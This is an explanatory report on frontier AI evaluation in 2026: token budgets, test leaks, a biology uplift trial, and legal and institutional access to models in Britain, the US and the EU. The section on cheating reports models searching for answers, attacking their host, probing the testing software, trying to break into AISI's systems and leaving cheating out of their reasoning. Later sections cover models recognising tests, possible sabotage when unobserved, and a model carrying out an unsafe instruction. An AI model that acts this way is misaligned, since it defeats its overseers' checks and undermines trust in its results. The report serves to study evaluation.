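The scoring was generous too. McFadyen and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any submitted answer was right, even if the model then replaced it with a wrong one. This is reasonable for hacking, because an attacker usually knows at once whether an attack has worked, but it would be misleading for laboratory biology, where a novice with fifty candidate protocols may not know which one is correct.

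On AISI's hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so their scores are lower bounds on what they can do.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, explains why token limits distort measurements of progress. A model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a skilled person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week-long task, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, its estimate of the best models' 80% time horizon on hacking tasks rose from about 2 hours to 14.

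Newer models gain more from extra tokens, so the trend in time horizons over the previous year was about 60% steeper at the higher token limit. That difference would shorten a doubling time of four months to two and a half.

AISI now tests models at several computing budgets and is trying to define a "minimum informative budget", the point beyond which more computing no longer lets a model complete harder tasks. Even a model that seems harmless when tested at that budget may not stay harmless, because people will build better tools for it. If a test used a smaller budget, falling token prices will let ordinary criminals afford attempts that the testers could not.

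### Cheating and leaked answers

A single real break-in proves that a model can break in, so a success seems to require fewer assumptions than a failure. However, the model may have found the answer without breaking in.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as taking a forbidden or out-of-scope action to reach the goal by an unintended shortcut. AISI had another language model read the full record of each run on its hacking tasks and flag suspicious actions. Staff repeatedly refined this monitor to reduce false alarms and estimated how much it missed by testing it on cheating they had found by hand.

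Every model tried to cheat in some runs, although nobody had told it to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

These are minimum figures because the monitor misses some cases, and they are too imprecise to rank models with similar rates. GPT-5.4 had 67 cases in 475 runs, so its true rate could be between about 11% and 18%.

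Some models searched the internet for solutions. Others attacked the computer they were running on, or probed the testing software for the answer. In one test that AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems.

AISI says that its staff read the records behind its published capability results and that, as far as they know, no model cheated successfully in them. The staff could have missed some cheating. Asking the models is not much help either, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time and often did not mention it in their written reasoning.

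Testers who catch a model cheating still have to decide how to score the affected runs. METR (2026) faced this choice with GPT-5.6 Sol in June. Counting cheating as failure gave a 50% time horizon of about 11 hours, counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, and discarding those runs gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

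Each way of scoring a run in which the model cheated has a drawback. A model that took a shortcut might have been able to solve the task honestly, so scoring the run as a failure may understate its ability. Scoring it as a success credits the model with a skill it did not use. Discarding the run loses information about long tasks, which METR needed most. For a claim about risk, it also matters how the model cheated. Breaking into the testing software takes real hacking skill, which a criminal could use even though it was out of scope for the test, whereas copying a published solution shows only that the model can search.

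Test answers can leak into a model's training data, or the model can find them during the test. NIST's testing centre, then called CAISI, searched its old records and found that models had looked online for walkthroughs and answers to capture-the-flag tasks and found them.

Leaked test questions can raise scores considerably. If a model could answer 40% of the questions without having seen them, but has memorised the answers to a fifth of them, it will score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4, or 52%. Such leaks make a dangerous capability look greater than it is, so they give no reason to doubt a low score. In a test of behaviour, leaks could make a model look safer than it is, because a model that has seen the scenarios in training may have learned to behave well only in those.

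Testers can protect themselves by keeping questions secret, as AISI does with its biology and chemistry sets. NIST has also started a programme that tests models on blind datasets, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Secret questions do not, however, stop a model from recognising that it is being tested.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, or deliberately underperform. It might also behave worse, because it believes its actions will have no consequences.

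Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use in *EvalDetectBench*. They collected 746 records of models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about every record, such as whether the conversation was an evaluation. They calculated the chance that a model would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones.

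These scores show what models can do when asked directly. They do not show that models consider the question unprompted or act on the answer. Li and colleagues also found a flaw in earlier work of this kind. All the models they compared tended to rate records produced by Claude models as more like real use, so the choice of records can change which model appears best.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tried to make an evaluation that models would not recognise as a test. They told four models that they were research assistants inside an AI company and gave them chances to sabotage safety research. The researchers copied the tools and message formats of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. On ordinary programming tasks, models trying to tell the imitation from AISI's own use of Claude Code did little better than chance, and the best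 model was right 62% of the time.

The sabotage scenarios were still recognisable, probably because real users seldom set such tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases without written reasoning and 36.3% with it. For an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%. When asked directly, however, Opus 4.5 was slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 at picking out the tests, so its lower figures do not prove that it recognised fewer tests.

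Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models. They call this initial evidence in the newer model's favour, but point out that a model might sabotage research only when it was confident it would not be caught. More runs would not solve this problem. A thousand clean runs would give a tight upper bound on how often a model misbehaves in situations it can recognise as tests, but that bound would not apply to other situations.

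There is some evidence that models behave more safely when they suspect a test. *SayDo* (2026) tested language models on hazardous tasks with simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. This correlation may not be causal, since the most blatantly dangerous tasks may both look most like tests and be the easiest to refuse. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was probably in a simulation where the right answer might be to refuse, but it still carried out the unsafe instruction.

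*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured. For now, testers can do no more than report how recognisable a test was alongside its result. AISI did this for its simulations of the July 2026 attack, so readers can tell that GPT-6 Astra usually recognised its surroundings as fake.

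### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

A valid test in biology can still fall far short of supporting a claim about risk. Frontier models outscore PhD-level experts on written troubleshooting questions, and in AISI's uplift study they greatly improved non-experts' chances of writing a feasible virus protocol. Both results are evidence that models give good written advice, but neither shows that a novice could follow it.

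In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help novices work in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use frontier models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models' safety filters were off. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work through five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. Nobody taught them any technique or told them which materials to use. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

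The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) did so. The difference is far from statistically significant.

The trial was too small to show that models make no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without a model and 40% with one. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval for the completion rate with a model runs from about a quarter of the rate without one to 2.6 times that rate. At the top of that range, about 17% of novices with a model would finish, compared with 6.6% of those without.

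The trial is evidence against very large effects. If models had multiplied the odds of finishing by 4.7, as they did for writing a protocol in AISI's study, about a quarter of the novices with models would have completed the core tasks, and the trial would very probably have detected that. So the large advantage in writing protocols did not fully carry over to laboratory work.

Other results point to a modest benefit. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. More of them reached 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In an analysis that pooled all the tasks, the estimated success rate on a typical task was 1.4 times as high with a model, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This is weaker evidence than the planned comparison because Hong and colleagues chose the analysis after the trial, partly in response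 to how few people had finished.

The records suggest why good written answers were not enough. Models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task. Two fifths of the participants with models never uploaded a photograph to one. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching someone. A specialist can also spot a bad answer and ask a better question, which a novice often cannot do, so a test written by and for experts may not measure how much a model helps novices.

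The trial also leaves out other factors that affect the risk. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, steps that would make a real attempt harder. But they had only eight weeks, four hours of training in using AI and no specialised biology software, and a determined group could have more time, more training and better software.

The trial provides even less evidence about later models. The participants used systems from mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, and had access to GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. Newer models may make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences, and novices may have become better at using them. Researchers can use the trial as a baseline for measuring such changes, but not to determine a current model's uplift.

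A repeat would also need to be larger. By the standard formula, detecting a rise in completion from 6.6% to 13.2% with 80% power would take at least 250 people in each group, over three times as many as Hong and colleagues had. Their trial ended in August 2025, and they published it in February 2026, after Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

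## Access to models and the legal power to demand it

The novices in the biology trial used models with their safety filters off. Customers cannot switch those filters off, so a developer had to agree. Much of the other evidence on frontier models also depends on a company's consent, and no law in Britain or the United States requires a company to consent.

### What each degree of access can prove

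With *public use*, a tester sends requests to a model and reads the replies, as any customer can. This is enough to show that the released product does something harmful, or that a particular jailbreak works on it. It gives poor evidence that a model lacks an ability, because the model may refuse a task it can do. Testers can use this method only after release.

*Use with safeguards removed* means that the developer turns off its filters or supplies a version of the model that does not refuse. Testers need this access to support claims about capability, and AISI had it for the tests on its cyber ranges. Testers who can use the model both with and without safeguards can also measure the safeguards, as AISI does when it records how long jailbreaks take.

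Some companies show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning. A tester who can read the reasoning itself can make better-founded claims about why a model acted as it did. Without it, for example, nobody would have known that GPT-6 Astra usually recognised AISI's simulations as fake. But models often leave things out of their reasoning, including their own cheating, so reasoning that shows nothing wrong is weak evidence of good intentions.

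The deepest access to a model covers its *weights*, the parameters set in training, and its *training records*. With the weights, a tester can train the model further to see whether a hidden ability emerges, or study its internal activity for signs that it recognises a test. Training records can show whether the test questions were in the training data and what behaviour the developer rewarded. Järviniemi and colleagues had no such records for Mythos 5, so their explanation of its bad reasoning remained tentative. Open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 give testers the weights, which anyone can train further, but only the developer, Z.ai in this case, knows exactly how the model was trained.

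An evaluator with complete access to one model still cannot tell whether the company is using a stronger one internally. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to review governance records, see how the company allocates its computing power, and interview staff. They propose four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and the second, which relies less on the company's own statements, is their near-term goal for the leading developers. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and they consider the top two levels not yet technically feasible. Evaluators today therefore rely partly on trust that the company has given them the model it says it has.

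### Invitation, contract and law

A company gives access *by invitation* when it decides separately for each model and can decline without penalty. Under a *contract*, it has promised access in advance on stated terms, although it can refuse to sign or renew. When the *law* requires access, the company faces a penalty if it refuses, and only a change in the law can end the obligation.

The phrase "voluntary agreement" can describe either of the first two. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies usually grant deep access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms few people see, so outsiders often cannot tell which of the two applies. Developers can also influence when such a test happens, what it covers and what the tester publishes.

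In early December 2026 the three main regimes compare as follows.

| | United Kingdom | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements with five developers, and a voluntary framework under an executive order | The AI Act |
| Tester | AISI | CAISSI, and security agencies for cyber capabilities | The AI Office |
| Timing | Before release, if the developer agrees | Before release; under the order, up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Once the model is on the EU market |
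| Legal penalty for refusing | None | None in the order | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Britain: three years of goodwill

The testing agreement companies made at Bletchley had gaps within a year. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that a parliamentary committee found the institute had been unable to get some developers' models before release, and that the committee called on the next government to name any company that had refused.

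Ministers have promised to close these gaps by law. Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun* quotes a February 2025 interview in which Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, confirmed that the voluntary agreements would become mandatory and was confident that President Trump would not object. That July, a minister told Parliament that the government would bring forward AI legislation, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). By August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was defending the voluntary system but would not rule out a law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

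It is also hard to find out how well the voluntary system works. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same early access to their latest models that Google DeepMind had given to Gemini 3. The government replied that it does not give a running commentary on such tests, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A company can therefore refuse access without public embarrassment.

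AISI has no legal power of its own to demand access to models. Britain's regulators also lack the power to test AI systems before release or to block the release of a dangerous one, as the Joint Committee on Human Rights notes in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (September 2026).

### The United States: voluntary on paper

Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the American testing centre in August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. The first two agreements give the centre access to major new models before and after release.

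In June 2026 President Trump added a second route, through the security agencies. Executive Order 14409, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out roughly this procedure:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities and set a threshold for concern.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets the threshold.
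3. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and protects secret government systems, decides after consulting other officials. A model that qualifies becomes a "covered frontier model".
4. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
5. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that, for example, operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

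NIST has only a consultative role in this, and the order does not mention its testing centre.

Thirty days is enough for tests that use question sets and cyber ranges. Even on AISI's hardest range, a typical successful run took under two days, and testers can do many runs at once. Thirty days is too short to measure uplift in the laboratory with an experiment like the eight-week biology trial, though this may not matter to the NSA, since the order covers only cyber capabilities.

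The case for secrecy is stronger for the test questions than for the rest of the process, because publishing them would make the test easier to game and might help hackers. It is less obvious why the definition of a covered model or the criteria for becoming a trusted partner should be secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which take no money from AI developers, act as independent assessors, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners.

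The agencies had 60 days to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that it was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. It was still unpublished in mid-October. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asked which models the framework covered, who could see it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

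Conner calls the result a "de facto" licensing system, although the order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing. Events since June partly support this description. Within two weeks of signing the order, the administration barred foreigners from using Anthropic's new Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic withdrew both models worldwide (iTnews, *Anthropic pulls Mythos-class models globally*). The restrictions were temporary. In July, Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Developers may legally decline to join the framework, but they have to consider what other action the government could take against their products.

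Anthropic objected to the June restrictions but said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. It said the restrictions had not met that standard.

### The European Union: a right to test, with limits

The EU's regime is the only one of the three that makes it unlawful for a developer to refuse access. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission, acting through the AI Office, evaluate a general-purpose model when the documents it has requested do not settle whether the developer is complying with the Act, or when it wants to investigate *systemic risks*, those serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. The Commission can demand access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code, and can appoint outside experts to do the testing. Article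 93 then lets it require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

The duties on developers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Act did not let the Commission enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Commission can now enforce them for new models, while developers of models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Act does not make a developer wait for the AI Office to test a model before releasing it, and it applies only to models that a company puts on the EU market. In September 2026 Anthropic gave ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, Mythos 5 rather than the newer Mythos 5.1, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations at the time, so the Office probably had no right to demand it.

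### Autumn 2026: Britain loses a model

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners on 1 September, and AISI had not tested it. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release tests. That June, a minister had told the House of Lords that AISI was among a handful of organisations to have access to both Mythos and Fable before release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

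*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) quotes a letter in which AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, explained the gap to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. De Zoete wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model. He also argued that AISI could still test models representing "industry-wide capability jumps", and gave the example of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which AISI had tested before release.

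This defence is fair on capability, because the leading companies' models tend to reach the same level within weeks of each other, as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did in the spring. It does not work for behaviour or safeguards. Mythos 5 attacked outsiders far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol in AISI's simulations, so a test of one company's model is a poor guide to how another's will behave.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until the US government had reviewed them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* reports that the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.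 A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose account appears in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

There is a sensible argument for letting the US government review a model first, because a model that can find holes in American government networks is dangerous in anyone else's hands until those holes are fixed. But the delay can easily deny AISI any access before public release, for example if the US review takes 30 days and the company releases the model on day 31.

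It is unclear whether the request explains what happened with Mythos 5.1. Mint writes that Anthropic appeared to have complied with the request, but the model had come out more than three weeks before Politico's story, and Anthropic had given no public explanation. A US official told Politico that American policy had been to review models first "with every new frontier model". If so, the Americans must have either finished reviewing GPT-6 Astra before AISI got early access to it or made an exception.

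On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) attributes this to work with developers and the US government. The talks had run from a gathering of AI developers at Dumfries House in Scotland to the UN General Assembly in New York, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*.

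The only model Narayan named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and Google was not part of the reported request. AISI's publications are better evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI were cooperating again. Its October study included Mythos 5.1, and for its December results it had access to GPT-6.2 Astra with the safeguards against hacking removed. Neither publication proves that AISI got the models before release.

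Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between Politico's story on the request and the Telegraph's on its reversal. The gap is nearly six weeks if counted from the launch of Mythos 5.1 to Narayan's announcement. No exact figure is possible, because ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely. Narayan did not promise that access would last. The Indian Express quotes the minister's warning that anyone who relies on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

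In July, after the restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee warned in *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities* that Britain risked losing access "at the whim of its partners".

### *Guardrails for growth*

On 18 November, Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which identifies ten gaps in Britain's protections against AI risk. The second is the lack of statutory powers to access models, and the third is the lack of independent checks on developers' safety claims.

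The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Its main proposals on testing are:

- Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to substantiate their safety claims and give independent evaluators "meaningful access".
- A material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment.
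- A new regulator, separate from AISI, could require independent verification, pause risky training, and delay or prohibit a release.
- Ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, AISI would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the rules.

The second proposal would be useful in cases like Mythos 5.1, an updated version of a model that AISI had already tested. Without it, a developer could submit one version for testing and then release a series of untested updates. The effect of the first proposal depends on how "meaningful" is defined. Access to a model without its safeguards would be enough to measure what the model can do, but not to find out whether its training had rewarded the wrong behaviour. A bill would need to specify the degree of access and whether AISI counts as one of the independent evaluators.

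The government had not published a formal reply by early December. In its most recent statements, it still relies on companies' consent. At the end of November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Burnham also wants an international agreement under which independent experts could check how developers manage risks. The changes to cybersecurity law that ministers were considering in October mostly concern protecting essential services and reporting incidents, and would not give AISI a right to test anything.

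### Should access be compulsory?

Voluntary access was quick to arrange. AISI was testing an unreleased frontier model within months of its founding, while the law that Kyle promised in February 2025 still does not exist. A willing company can also give testers more than a statute would probably require, as Anthropic did when it helped investigate the July incident. A company that hands over a model only because the law requires it may provide the minimum and have its lawyers answer testers' questions.

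OpenAI's representative also told Byrne's committee that the company would treat a warning from AISI or the intelligence agencies as a top priority and could halt a model's training or release. Anthropic's representative said it would withdraw a model if shown convincing evidence of danger. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reports both promises and adds that the companies can't always switch off a model that runs on somebody else's computers. The companies would also decide for themselves what evidence is convincing.

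Separating AISI from the regulator, as the committee proposes, should preserve some of this cooperation, but not all of it. If AISI's findings could lead the regulator to ban a model, a company would still have reason to be guarded with both.

When access depends on goodwill, the company being tested chooses when to grant it. The developers most likely to refuse may be the ones with something to hide, in which case results from the willing companies would make the industry look safer than it is. A tester that needs a company's permission to test its next model also has a reason to be lenient about the current one. AISI has not obviously been lenient, since its August report on Mythos 5 was damning. Anthropic then launched its next Mythos model without AISI's tests. Nothing shows that the two events are connected, and de Zoete's letter points to a different explanation, but a legal right to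 test would remove the suspicion that they are.

However, a British law would probably not have given AISI access to Mythos 5.1. Parliament could make testing a condition of offering a model in Britain, but Anthropic was not offering this one there. If the White House forbade sharing a model and Britain demanded it, an American company could keep the model out of Britain. Even the EU, which has a much larger market to bargain with, has a law that does not cover models that stay in the United States.

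The best case is therefore for limited compulsion. A law could guarantee AISI basic access, such as use with safeguards removed, to every frontier model that a company offers in Britain, and require AISI to publish which companies had complied. Deeper access could remain voluntary. Such a law would stop developers that want British customers from quietly refusing basic access, but Britain would still have to negotiate with the US government over models it wants to keep in the United States. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI should also do more work that needs no privileged access, such as helping British companies become trusted testers and researching ways to verify claims about AI systems.

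## Organisation, funding and independence

A legal right to test models would be of little use to an evaluation body that could not afford specialists or whose minister could rewrite its reports. How much outsiders can trust a finding depends partly on who funds the testers, appoints their director and decides what they test.

### Four kinds of independence

An evaluation body is *independent* to the extent that its findings would be the same whoever stood to gain or lose from them. It needs independence in four respects:

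- *From the companies it tests.* No developer can shape or suppress a finding, or punish the body for it.
- *From ministers.* Politicians decide what to do about a finding, but they cannot alter it or dismiss the people who produced it.
- *In money.* Nobody with a stake in the results can cut the budget in response to them.
- *In choice of questions.* The body decides for itself which dangers and which models to examine.

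An evaluation body can be independent in one respect but not in others. Taxpayers fund AISI, so developers cannot cut its budget, but it needs their consent to test their unreleased models.

A minister can also choose what an evaluation body studies without thereby gaining any say over its results. In February 2025, for example, the technology secretary renamed AISI, dropped bias from its research subjects and gave it a new team on criminal misuse. The team was to work with the Home Office on subjects such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.

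Politicians can control an evaluation body while being hostile to a company. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director of the American centre, and the White House removed Burns four days later. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* links the removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. A director who can be removed that quickly is not independent of politicians, even if they are not deferring to industry.

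### AISI, at the centre of government

AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, broke up that department. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) transfers AISI to the Cabinet Office, the ministry that supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the rest of government. Computer Weekly reported that a minister, Ruth Anderson, said AISI would be part of the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. That office also houses an AI Taskforce, which is meant to drive the government's AI strategy and find opportunities for growth.

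The move should help AISI get a warning to the Prime Minister quickly. It also puts the testers in the same office as people whose job is to promote the technology, though the old department promoted AI too. Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports a warning from AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, that civil servants leave when faced with random reorganisations.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) puts its funding at £66 million a year. It also has priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion and can give out more than £15 million in research grants. Larger figures in the press presumably cover several years. Mint's *AI oversight* says the government gave AISI £240 million in 2025, and *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times article carried by The Indian Express, puts the government's backing at £360 million.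 In October 2026 the Chancellor promised AISI an additional £120 million, but HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives no period for this sum. If it is new money spread over three years, AISI's annual budget will rise to about £106 million.

AISI says it has over 100 technical staff. The New York Times put its total staff at roughly 100, while the Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO* describes growth "from dozens to hundreds of staff" in two years. The Times figure may leave out policy and operations staff.

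To compete with AI companies, the AI Security Institute (AISI) pays technical staff a "technical talent allowance" on top of the normal civil service salary. It can hire people of almost any nationality for these jobs and sponsor their visas, and it offers researchers opportunities to publish. One recruit, the Harvard-educated computer scientist Xander Davies, turned down the usual technology job in San Francisco and leads a red team at AISI. However, AISI warns applicants that ordinary security clearance usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest level usually requires ten. Not every job needs clearance, but AISI may be unable to use newly arrived experts on classified questions about weapons, which are the best reason for having a government tester.

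The research teams cover more than the hacking and biology tests that get most attention. One team studies *control*, which means overseeing a model safely even if it is somewhat misaligned. Others work on safeguards, alignment, autonomy, how AI influences people's opinions, and how society can withstand its effects.

AISI had three directors between September 2025 and August 2026. Its founding director, Oliver Ilott, was promoted within the department. Adam Beaumont, former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, then served as interim director, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August and Henry de Zoete took over, as reported in UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

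De Zoete, the new director, led the work of setting up AISI while he was the Prime Minister's AI adviser, a post that ended in July 2024 according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. Trendall (2026) reports in *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* that he also advised the Conservative minister Michael Gove and was digital director of the Vote Leave campaign. A Labour government appointed him, which suggests that party loyalty was not the reason for his appointment.

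Jade Leung's two jobs are a clearer example of how close AISI is to ministers. Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's AI adviser until stepping back from both roles at the end of September 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announces Leung's appointment to two other roles, vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the AI Taskforce. An adviser who understands the tests can explain them to a Prime Minister better than a written summary could. But the same person may have to advise on a policy and then oversee evidence that it is failing. This creates a temptation to alter findings, though it is not evidence that anyone has done so.

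A body this close to ministers needs scrutiny from Parliament, but one committee had trouble arranging it. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained to de Zoete that AISI had left a request for a meeting in July unconfirmed until September, then proposed a date when members would be away. The delay may have been innocent, because AISI had changed ministries and directors over those weeks and was investigating the Mythos 5 attack.

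### CAISSI, in a standards agency

The American centre is housed in NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department. Transformer reports that many people think the centre has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, who previously led alignment research at OpenAI.

CAISI has very little money. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* also reports an appropriation of $10 million for fiscal 2026 and for each of the two previous years.

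The larger sums are only proposals. A bill to establish the centre permanently in law would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs about $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre would require.

At about $1.33 to the pound, the rate The New York Times used, the British AISI's £66 million is $88 million, or nearly nine times the American budget. In July, Transformer estimated that AISI had almost six times the budget and more than three times the staff of its American counterpart.

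Most of the difference in funding goes on staff. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year including overheads (an invented figure), $10 million pays for 40 specialists and nothing else. Automated tests are much cheaper. Twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's hardest cyber range come to about $2,000, at a median cost of $168 a run. An evaluation body with little money can still run good automated tests on a few models, but it will struggle to build new ranges, investigate strange results or pay for laboratory studies with human participants.

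Leadership has been another weakness. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* that Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after roughly three months. Since then the head of NIST has also served as acting director, so the centre has no full-time director with the authority to defend it.

Politicians also strongly influence what the centre studies. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told it to assess both American and foreign systems, with a focus on how adversaries' technology was spreading and whether it contained backdoors, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. Those are reasonable things to test, but the centre has only a few dozen staff, so testing Chinese models leaves less time for American ones, and the public record may then make American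 models look better than they are.

### The pull of the White House

In October 2026 the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. According to CNA, Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the centre. In November the Associated Press wrote that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The Information and the Associated Press both relied on anonymous sources, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions.

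Critics fear that political staff will change or tone down findings to please the technology industry. An informal arrangement makes this harder to detect, because no published rule sets out who may see a draft or ask for changes. The White House also negotiates with the same companies about releases and has already removed one director. Testers who embarrassed a company the president favoured, or cleared one the president disliked, would have good reason to worry about their jobs.

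One argument for the move is that the centre lacks influence, and independent reports don't protect anyone if people in power don't read them. The centre tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models days before the government restricted them in June, but Transformer found that the centre's evaluations seemed to have little bearing on the decision. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department showed why the centre's leaders should be closer to decisions on AI.

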